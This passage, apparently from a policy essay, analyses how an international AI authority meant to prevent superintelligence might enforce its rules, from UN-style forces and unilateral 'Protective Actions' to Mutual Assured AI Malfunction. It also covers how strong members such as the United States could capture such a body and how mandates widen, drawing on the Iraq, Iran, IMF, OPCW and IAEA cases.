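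### An army for the authority

The treaty drafts do not create the "militarized international bodies" that Reason's reviewer expected. Governments have failed once before to create a much more modest international force.

Under Article 43 of the 1945 UN Charter, members promised to make troops and bases available to the Security Council on terms they would negotiate later. The military chiefs of the five permanent members were to direct these forces. In 1947 the United States wanted a much larger force than the others did, while the Soviet Union insisted that all five contribute equally and that the troops go home soon after each operation. The talks had stalled by 1948, and no country has ever signed an agreement under Article 43. Today governments lend soldiers to the UN for particular peacekeeping missions and can call them home.

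The planned force would not have threatened any of the five great powers, because each could have vetoed its use. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic offences, but even without it, disarming the Soviet Union would have required forces able to win a war against a great power. Such forces could have defeated almost any other country too. An AI authority with that kind of army would be very close to the world government its critics fear.

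### A council that authorises its members

The UN has no army, so the Security Council authorises members to use theirs. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the council can declare a threat to peace, impose sanctions and, if sanctions are inadequate, approve military action. Approval needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

Before 1990 the council backed a full-scale war only once, in Korea in 1950, when the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In 1990 it authorised members to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 2011 it authorised them to protect civilians in Libya. It has never authorised force against any of its five permanent members. The United States vetoed resolutions deploring its invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and Russia vetoed one deploring its invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

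The veto can also stop a council from cancelling an old authorisation. The 1990 resolution on Iraq had no end date, and the United States and Britain cited it in 2003 to justify their invasion after failing to get a new resolution. Either country could have vetoed an attempt to cancel it. An AI council whose founders had vetoes would have the same problem unless each authorisation expired automatically.

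Under the dispute article of the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, ordering a country to give up chips, calling for sanctions or recommending that members use force. The United States and China could each block such a decision. The fifteen-seat council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft could rule against either country by majority vote, but to use force it would have to find countries willing to attack a nuclear power.

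Voting also takes time. A country accused under the MIRI agreement has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before they attack, but the agreement does not require them to.

### Members that act on their own judgment

The MIRI agreement allows any member to take "Protective Actions" without a vote. A member with "credible evidence" that somebody is building superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The target may be another member or a country that never joined or has left. Members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but they can skip these in an emergency.

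The agreement does limit what an attacker may do. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not annex territory, overthrow the government or pursue wider military aims. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over a "measured" attack.

However, the attacker does not have to publish its evidence or show it to anyone beforehand. The council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise the attacker, but either the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. The draft in If Anyone Builds It lets a majority of the council condemn any attacker, which is a better check but still comes after the bombing.

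The second draft also makes the case for an attack easier to prove. It counts any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. If a company secretly trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, an attacker would only have to show the size of the training run to establish such an attempt, though it would still have to argue that force was necessary and proportionate.

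Even good intelligence can produce many false accusations when real violations are rare. Suppose 500 sites look suspicious and five of them hide forbidden projects. If analysts correctly identify 90 percent of those five and wrongly accuse 2 percent of the rest, they will make four or five correct accusations and about ten false ones. More than two-thirds of the accusations will be wrong. Inspectors could clear most of the wrongly accused sites, but only if the accuser gave them time to look.

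The legal basis for attacking non-members is also doubtful. The MIRI agreement relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read this to include an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack, even if its result might be catastrophic. Members could consent in advance to actions on their own territory, but non-members have given no such consent, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

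Scher and colleagues reply that governments will do what they think their security requires whatever a treaty says, so it is safer to have written rules that limit what they do. Clear rules probably would prevent some miscalculations. But the promise not to retaliate would also make an attack less risky, and a great power might find a false accusation about AI a more useful excuse for attacking than any it has now.

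#### Yudkowsky's case for lawful force

In his 2023 Time essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) explains why he considers such force different from ordinary violence. People know they can avoid the state's force by paying their taxes, and he wants countries to be equally sure they can avoid airstrikes by not building superintelligence. He rejects attacks on AI companies by individuals, partly because other companies would carry on. He also rejects nuclear strikes, since conventional missiles could destroy a data centre.

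Yudkowsky's main example is North Korea, which he says is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he argues, the United States and China should tell it plainly to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would take the risk. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise accepts "even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate". It predicts that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence anyway.

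Predictable force is better than unpredictable force, but law also needs a judge independent of the enforcer. In the North Korean example, the two countries that feel threatened also judge the evidence and carry out the attack. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that states often use violence capriciously once their leaders start making exceptions to their own rules. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "uniform and universal", but he does not explain who would use it against an American or Chinese data centre.

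He also answers the charge that a ban would require a global tyranny by pointing out that an ordinary treaty system greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that countries can restrain a technology without a world government, but weaker evidence that they can stop it completely. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite the system, and Yudkowsky believes a single superintelligence would be fatal.

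### Sabotage without an authority

Even without a treaty, rival countries might stop each other from building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They expect that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all others. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it wouldn't, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to start such a project. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

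The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but MAIM means acting before the danger arrives. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It suggests that the clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

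AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals may struggle to see when this is happening. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that countries could agree on earlier warning signs as they learned more about each other's projects.

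The threat may also fail to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a country loses about as much by stopping its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it might as well continue. They also warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that a series of escalating warnings would at least slow a determined country and reveal its intentions. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but it does not show that MAIM would prevent a war.

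In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford is more sceptical of the whole idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats threats of sabotage as a possible default if countries fail to agree on anything better, but leaves open how stable they would be. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

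MAIM has no central body that anyone could capture, but it protects only countries with strong cyber forces or missiles. MAIM might also lead to an international authority. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will push rivals towards inspections and enforceable agreements. If that happened, the countries best at sabotage would have most of the bargaining power.

Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the temptation to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also seeks to deter conflict through resilience. A country that could withstand a rival's AI would have less reason to bomb it. But resilience would be little help against a superintelligence that nobody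 controlled, the danger that concerns MIRI.

| Design | Who decides to attack | Evidence needed | Who could stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority with its own army | The authority | Whatever its charter requires | A council veto, if there is one, or a stronger army |
| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen members, without a veto | Whatever persuades them | Any permanent member, before the vote |
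| MIRI agreement | Any member | "Credible evidence", as the attacker judges it | The council, afterwards, unless the United States or China objects |
| If Anyone Builds It's draft | Any member | The same, but breaking the training limits counts as proof of intent | A majority of the council, afterwards |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Any rival | Its own intelligence | Nobody, except by threatening to retaliate |

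### Preventive attacks on Iraq and Iran

Governments have used force several times to stop a country from getting nuclear weapons. The record is much less reassuring than *If Anyone Builds It* suggests when it mentions the American strike on Iran under the heading "This method has worked before". Scher and colleagues also cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions.

#### Osirak, 1981

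On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said that Iraq meant to use it to make bombs. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was subject to IAEA inspection. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no penalty on Israel.

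The attack ended Iraq's best chance of making plutonium, but it also seems to have made Iraq's leaders more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that it triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, though the programme had to take a slower technical route. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared sites but missed the secret work, and they discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War.

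#### Iraq, 2003

The threat of an American invasion helped get inspectors back into Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors asked for more time, but they had to leave on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

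American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, one of the main sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, admitted that he had lied. The invasion ended the UN inspections that were showing that Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme, and the United States did not let UNMOVIC return.

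The US and British governments had called their evidence credible. A rule that lets the attacker judge its own evidence would not have prevented the invasion, though the MIRI agreement's ban on regime change would have made the invasion harder to justify.

#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. That day Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location seventeen months later.

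The United States joined the bombing of Iran nine days after it began. Together the attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate as 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

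Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. At a Security Council meeting in October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi urged Iran to let inspectors in immediately (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). As of November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Without inspections, outsiders cannot tell how far either round of attacks set back Iran's ability to make a bomb.

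The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and argue that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replies that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. The bombing did interrupt the inspections, but Iran has since chosen to keep the inspectors out. It has an obvious reason to do so if it thinks their findings might help someone choose the next bombing targets.

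#### What an attack could do to an AI project

Bombing might delay an AI project more than it delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. A large data centre is hard to hide, and a country without its own chip factories would struggle to replace thousands of chips. But developers could copy the model weights to another site in hours, whereas Iran had to move its uranium by road. Survivors of an attack would also have good reason to split their remaining chips into groups too small for inspectors to notice.

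An attack could damage the monitoring that the rest of an AI treaty depends on. Under the MIRI agreement, force must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat has ended, but verification would probably require the attacked country to let inspectors back in. The threat of force got inspectors back into Iraq in 2002, but the attacks on Iran have so far reduced inspectors' access there.

### Who could be forced to obey

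Iraq and Iran could not retaliate on anything like the scale of a great power. Nobody bombed North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but they did not stop the programme. An AI authority that depended on its members' armies could similarly coerce a small country with a secret data centre, but not the United States or China, which have by far the largest AI industries.

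An authority strong enough to coerce those two would solve this problem, but then nobody else could resist it. A weak authority is also dangerous, because it can give a strong member legal cover for attacking a weak one. This matters less if the great powers follow the rules because they fear superintelligence themselves, as *If Anyone Builds It* predicts, since force would then be necessary only against a few reckless governments. But if one great power changed its mind, the treaty would have no safe way to stop it.

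Chips that need regular permission to operate might let an authority shut down a great power's data centres without military force. The authority would then have power over every company, ministry and army that relied on those chips. If the United States and China shared control of the permissions, their ability to coerce each other would depend on whether both had to agree to a shutdown. If so, each could protect its own data centres; otherwise, either could disable the other's.

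## Control of the agency by its most powerful member

An international AI authority would need the United States and China more than any other members, because most frontier AI comes from those two countries. Each could therefore influence the authority in ways not set out in its treaty. Capture occurs when a member gains control of a body meant to restrain it or to serve all members. A strong member can capture an organisation through its votes, money, senior posts, supply of information and experts, control of equipment, or threats to leave.

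### Why strong countries get exceptions

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organisations have both written and unwritten rules. The written rules govern ordinary business and give weak countries more say than their power alone would. The unwritten rules let a strong country take over temporarily when it cares a great deal about a decision. Weak countries accept this because the strong one might otherwise leave, which would make the organisation much less valuable to them.

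*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) distinguishes formal, informal and structural power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the organisation's head or shaping a proposal before anyone votes on it. Structural power comes from having a good alternative to membership, especially one that would hurt the other members.

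If a powerful member overrides the rules too often, the others stop trusting the organisation and may leave, so powerful members usually save their influence for important cases. Stone thinks the United States has gone too far at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, an account of a talk about his book, he said the United States has 17 percent of the IMF's votes but "runs the show".

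Stone expects more informal control where power is very unequal, and finds it easier to exercise where officials have wide discretion. Both conditions would apply to the authority in the MIRI draft. Its Director-General could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, and its technical staff would decide which research to ban. A government might get the decision it wanted by persuading these officials in private, without winning a vote.

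### Votes and vetoes

The IMF lends to countries that are short of foreign currency. Members' votes depend mainly on the size of their economies, and the United States has about 16.5 percent of the total. The most important decisions, such as changing members' shares, need 85 percent, so the United States is the only country that can block them alone. In 2010 the members agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, which delayed it for every member.

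If an AI authority had one member with 52 percent of the votes and four with 12 percent each, the largest member could decide everything alone under simple majority rule.

If a decision needs 67 percent, the large member must find two partners, which brings the total to 76 percent. It can win with any of six pairs of small members, any of four groups of three, or all four, which makes 11 winning combinations. Its vote is decisive in all 11, since the proposal would fail without it. Each small member is decisive only when exactly one other small member has joined the large one, which happens in three combinations. That makes 11 + 4 × 3 = 23 decisive votes. A member's share of these votes, called its Banzhaf share, is a common measure of voting power.

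| Votes needed | Partners the large member needs | Winning combinations | Large member's Banzhaf share | Each small member's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | None | 16 | 100 percent | 0 |
| 67 percent | Two | 11 | 11/23 (48 percent) | 3/23 (13 percent) |
| 85 percent | Three | 5 | 5/17 (29 percent) | 3/17 (18 percent) |

The large member seems to lose most of its power as the threshold rises, but it always keeps a veto, because the four small members have only 48 percent between them. A high threshold helps the small members stop the large member from using the authority against them, but it doesn't let them do the same to the large member. MacAskill's joint AGI project, in which the United States would have 52 percent, has the same weakness.

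A veto's power depends on what happens when members cannot agree. If the authority needs a vote to punish a violation, a member can use its veto to protect the violator. A member can also use its veto to shut down someone else's project if research permits expire unless members renew them.

### Money and favours

IMF loans need only a simple majority, so the United States cannot veto them alone. But researchers have found signs of American influence on lending by studying the UN Security Council. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. Their votes are valuable to the great powers only during those terms, so researchers can compare how the IMF treats the same country before, during and after its term.

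Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. A seat on the council brought a country 59 percent more aid on average, or about $16 million a year. To identify the years when votes mattered most, they counted New York Times articles about the council. Members got almost nothing extra in the quietest years, but in the busiest years their aid rose by nearly 170 percent. Aid went up in the year a country was elected to the council and fell back soon after it left. If a seat had merely drawn attention to a poor country's needs, the extra aid would probably have lasted longer.

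The UN's own development aid rose by only 8 percent on average, which could easily be chance, but by 53 percent in the busiest years. Most of the effect seems to have come from UNICEF, the children's agency, which had always had an American head. Kuziemko and Werker caution that donors can earmark contributions to UN agencies, so the United States may have been directing only its own money.

The IMF lends money that belongs to all its members. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) examined 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were in IMF programmes 34 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other countries, though their loans were no larger. *Development aid and international politics* (2009), by the same researchers, found that temporary council members also got more World Bank projects but not larger loans.

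IMF loans come with conditions, such as cutting a budget deficit. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, looked at 314 loan arrangements from 1992 to 2008 and found that council members had about 30 percent fewer conditions. The average programme had about eight, so council members had two or three fewer.

These studies compared members with non-members but did not look at how the members voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected the votes on 2,530 council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Temporary members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year got 42 percent more American aid, 51 percent more IMF lending and 51 percent more World Bank lending. Those that disagreed even once got no clear increase in any of the three. The IMF figure includes years without a loan as zeros, so it may reflect more frequent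 loans rather than larger ones.

The United States mostly rewarded its friends with direct aid, while less friendly countries got money through the IMF and the World Bank. Dreher and colleagues think the US government did this because voters and Congress would object to direct payments to unfriendly governments but were less likely to notice a loan from an international organisation.

Countries could also lose money for voting against the United States. In 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. As Dreher and colleagues recount, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Yemen's ambassador that this was "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". The United States cut off $70 million in aid, and Yemen did not get an IMF programme for six years.

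The rise from 28 to 34 percent is modest, and countries' economic problems still had a large effect on who borrowed, so American influence did not determine most IMF lending. But the studies suggest that a strong member can use one organisation to gain support in another. An AI authority would also have favours to give, such as quick approval of training runs, fewer inspections, or access to advanced models. Governments that wanted them might support the authority's strongest members on trade or war.

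A large contributor can also threaten to stop paying its dues, though this does not always work. The United States paid 22 percent of UNESCO's budget until 2011, when it stopped because the members had admitted Palestine. UNESCO had to cut its programmes but did not expel Palestine.

### Senior posts

A member that chooses an organisation's senior officials may be able to influence them without giving them orders. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other 14 members of the Security Council supported. His successors knew they would need American approval to be reappointed.

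A member can also stop an organisation from working by blocking appointments. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear cases. Stone had thought in 2013 that the WTO was fairly well protected from informal pressure because the people who settled its disputes had to give legal reasons. The council in the MIRI draft would appoint the Director-General by consensus, so the United States or China could keep the post empty.

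#### José Bustani, 2002

The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members appointed him for four years in 1997, and in 2000 they unanimously gave him a second term, due to end in May 2005. He tried to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors could have gone there while the American government was making its case against Saddam Hussein.

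Early in 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall Bustani, and Brazil refused. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organisation and acting without consulting its members. Bustani believed the real reason was Iraq. In March an American motion of no confidence failed to get the necessary two-thirds majority in the OPCW's executive council. The United States then called for a special meeting of all members. There were reports that it would withhold its dues, 22 percent of the budget, if Bustani stayed.

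On 22 April, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions did not count, so about a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to remove him. The United States had only one vote and no veto.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. According to the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas, he argued that the members had given in to political pressure and that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason to dismiss him. In July 2003 the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set aside the dismissal. The tribunal held that international officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if members could dismiss them at will. It awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in damages.

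He did not get his job back. An Argentine diplomat had already been running the OPCW for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq in March. The ruling might make members more careful about dismissing the next head, but it came too late to protect the organisation's independence when it mattered most. An AI authority that had to act within weeks would need a much faster court.

#### Yukiya Amano, 2009

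The Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano narrowly won the 2009 contest to lead the IAEA. Most Western countries supported him, while many developing countries preferred Abdul Minty of South Africa. In the final vote on 2 July, 23 members of the agency's board voted for Amano, 11 voted against him and one abstained. This was just enough for the two-thirds majority he needed, and he would have lost if the abstaining member had voted no.

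In late 2010 newspapers published American diplomatic cables about Amano that WikiLeaks had obtained. In July 2009 the American mission in Vienna reported that he credited his election to the United States, Australia and France, and thought American pressure on Argentina had been particularly decisive. The diplomats saw the months before he took office as a chance to influence his thinking. In October they reported that he had assured them he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. He had also told them that he would have to make some concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be independent.

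The cables give only the American side of these conversations. Diplomats like to report success, and a new head has good reason to reassure the agency's largest contributor. In November 2011, the IAEA under Amano published evidence that Iran had worked on designing a nuclear weapon, relying partly on intelligence from more than ten member states. This helped the American case for sanctions. But after the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the agency kept reporting that Iran was observing the deal's limits, which was unwelcome in Washington. The cables are good evidence that Amano and the Americans agreed on a lot when he started, but not that the Americans could dictate his findings.

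The United States had failed to remove Amano's predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, who contradicted its claims about Iraqi uranium in 2003. It opposed a third term for him in 2005 but found little support and gave up. ElBaradei kept his post because other governments resisted American pressure, whereas in Bustani's case 43 of them abstained.

### Information, experts and computers

An AI authority would depend on countries with good satellites and spies to tell its inspectors where to look. When the United States took over the UN's eavesdropping in Iraq in 1998, it could decide how much of the material the UN's inspectors saw. A member that supplied most of an AI authority's tips could direct inspections towards its rivals without lying, by withholding information about itself and its allies.

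The authority could hire its own analysts to check these tips, but most people who understand frontier training work for American or Chinese companies. Some of those it hired would expect to return to those companies or would still own shares in them. Governments could also lend experts, who might remain loyal to the governments that sent them.

The authority would need computers to test models and check training runs. If it used American chips or rented an American company's data centres, the US government could put pressure on the supplier. The International Criminal Court, which the United States has never joined, has had a similar problem. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court, but the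 court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

The authority could reduce this dependence by owning its computers and buying from several countries. It would still need replacement chips and software updates, and few companies can supply those for the most advanced systems.

### Threats to leave

A member's threat to leave an organisation is most effective when the organisation cannot do its job without that member. UNESCO could continue without the United States, but an agreement to stop superintelligence probably could not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Either country could therefore wreck the agreement quickly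 by leaving, while most other countries could do much less damage.

Stone points out that a country uses structural power best when it never has to carry out its threat. If officials expected the United States to leave over an inspection, they might never propose the inspection. The authority's records would then contain no veto or dispute, so outsiders could easily mistake capture for agreement.

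### Joint rule by the United States and China

The MIRI draft's original two-member council would give the United States and China half of the decisive votes each, and everyone else none. Because neither could capture the council alone, this would protect against a single dominant country better than the IMF's rules do.

But the two countries could agree to use the authority against everyone else. For example, they could raise the training limit for a joint project on their own territory while keeping it at 10^24 FLOP elsewhere. No other government could vote against this, and the two countries might present it as the cautious, supervised development that Scher and colleagues hope will eventually follow the ban.

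In Stone's theory, weak countries protect themselves by leaving when membership becomes worse than being outside. Under the MIRI draft, however, a country that left would lose its large chip clusters and could be attacked if it tried to build forbidden AI. These rules are meant to stop countries from escaping the ban, but they also remove the usual limit on how badly strong members can treat weak ones.

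Rivals have cooperated to restrict other countries before. In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred all other members from having them. The other members won some changes, including a promise of disarmament negotiations, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons.

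The United States and China might also find it hard to cooperate for long. Each would fear helping the other gain an advantage and would want support from other countries. Deadlock may therefore be more likely than joint rule, particularly if one of them wanted to inspect the other. The danger of joint rule would be greatest if both governments saw newcomers as a greater threat than each other.

Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, would be an obvious candidate. The United States and China would both have to approve its admission. Another member with a veto would make it harder for the two great powers to exploit the rest, but also harder for the council to agree on anything.

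### Whether membership restrains a strong country

A country strong enough to capture an AI authority could already do a lot of harm without one. Forethought defends the large American share in MacAskill's project partly by arguing that the most likely alternative also involves American domination. On this view, even a weak role for other countries would be better than none.

International rules do not stop a strong country that is determined to ignore them, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* says the WTO appears helpless to stop America's trade wars. But membership can make a country behave better even if nobody can force it to. Stone argues that the United States finds military force cheaper and more effective when an international organisation supports it. To keep that support valuable, the United States has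 to let the organisation disagree with it sometimes.

The argument works well for powers that the strongest member already has. The United States can already stop selling chips to a country, spy on its data centres or bomb them, so an authority that made it explain its actions might improve matters. The argument is much weaker for powers that only the authority could provide. American agents got into Iraq in 1998 because they came as UN staff. Through an AI authority, the strongest member might get other countries to give it access to their data centres, name their researchers and promise not to build frontier AI.

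If the strongest member captured a single project with a monopoly, it would gain the most advanced AI in the world, and the other members would already have promised not to compete. It would gain little more than some helpful reports from capturing a scientific panel.

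## How international bodies have widened their mandates

An international AI authority might gain tasks or powers that its founders never meant to give it, even if no single member controlled it. Critics call this mission creep. The authority's officials could find new problems to work on, interpret the treaty more broadly, or ask for stronger powers after a crisis. Many international bodies have grown like this. Some of the growth was useful, and much of it gave nobody new power over anyone else.

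### Why mandates grow

Governments that disagree can often still sign a vaguely worded treaty, which leaves the officials who apply it to decide what it covers. The IMF's founding articles list high employment and real income among its aims, which almost any policy affects. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, quotes an Australian Treasury paper on this problem: "The challenge is knowing when to stop".

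Officials may themselves help widen the mandates of international organisations. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore argued that these organisations are bureaucracies with an authority of their own. People defer to them because they seem to apply impersonal rules and expert knowledge. This lets their staff define what counts as "development" or who counts as a "refugee", and new work follows from the definitions. The UN refugee agency, for example, started in 1951 with people who had fled their own countries, but now also helps people displaced within them. *Rules for the World*, a later book by Barnett and Finnemore, describes how the IMF used its expertise to reach further into national economies. This can happen without anyone seeking power, because an economist who traces a budget deficit to badly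 run state companies will naturally want to do something about the companies.

Organisations also look for new work when the old work runs out. The IMF lost one of its main jobs in the early 1970s, when the system of fixed exchange rates that it supervised collapsed. Former senior officials told Liu that when there is no financial crisis, its leaders "need to look for other things to do". Crises also widen mandates, because frightened governments grant powers quickly.

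The rival view is that mandates grow mainly because strong members want them to. A government that wants something done abroad may find it easier to use an existing organisation than to create one. Babb and Buira (2004) call this "mission push" in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective*.

Liu tested the two views on 630,500 job advertisements that 234 international bodies published between 2007 and 2024. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suddenly made AI an important subject for governments. Liu treated the largest economy in each body as its leading member and checked whether that country then talked more about AI in its UN speeches. Where it did, the body's focus on telecommunications and AI rose by about 24 percentage points compared with bodies working on distant subjects such as animal health. Bodies whose leading members showed less interest did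 not expand in this way. Bodies could also cut back, as organisations dominated by the United States did on climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

Liu's interviews with 14 staff members suggest that senior officials usually start the expansion themselves, by guessing what the leading member will want. Sometimes they go too far. American officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, for example, told the IMF to concentrate on economics instead of climate. The leading member therefore has a lot of influence over the direction of expansion, even though officials often take the initiative. Job advertisements show what an organisation's staff work on, but not whom they can compel.

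### Implied powers

International law lets organisations use some powers that their treaties do not mention. In September 1948 assassins killed the UN's mediator in Palestine, Folke Bernadotte. The UN Charter did not say whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harming its agents, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN could make claims on behalf of people injured while working for it. The Court reasoned that the UN has unwritten powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties". It sends people on dangerous missions, and they can work independently only if they do not have to rely on their own governments for protection. The Court's predecessor had applied the same principle of unwritten powers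 to the International Labour Organization in 1926.

All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself, but four opposed letting it claim for the victims. One of the four, the American Green Hackworth, argued that unwritten powers could come only from powers that the Charter expressly granted. The majority derived unwritten powers from the UN's purposes and functions.

This difference could matter a great deal for an AI authority. Suppose its treaty gave it the purpose of preventing superintelligence and the power to inspect data centres. On Hackworth's view, it could also do whatever was necessary for those inspections, such as bringing measuring equipment. On the majority's view, it might claim any power essential to preventing superintelligence, and what is essential would change with the technology. But the power in the 1949 case was modest. A right to ask for compensation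 does not force a government to pay, and the International Court of Justice stressed in its summary that the UN was "certainly not a super-state".

The Court went further in 1962, after France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN troops in the Middle East and the Congo. It advised, by nine votes to five, that all members could be charged for these operations, although the Charter does not mention peacekeeping. It also presumed that the UN was acting within its powers when its actions were appropriate to its purposes. Under this presumption, an objector has to show that the organisation exceeded its powers, which is much harder than asking it to cite the article that grants them.

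### The International Monetary Fund

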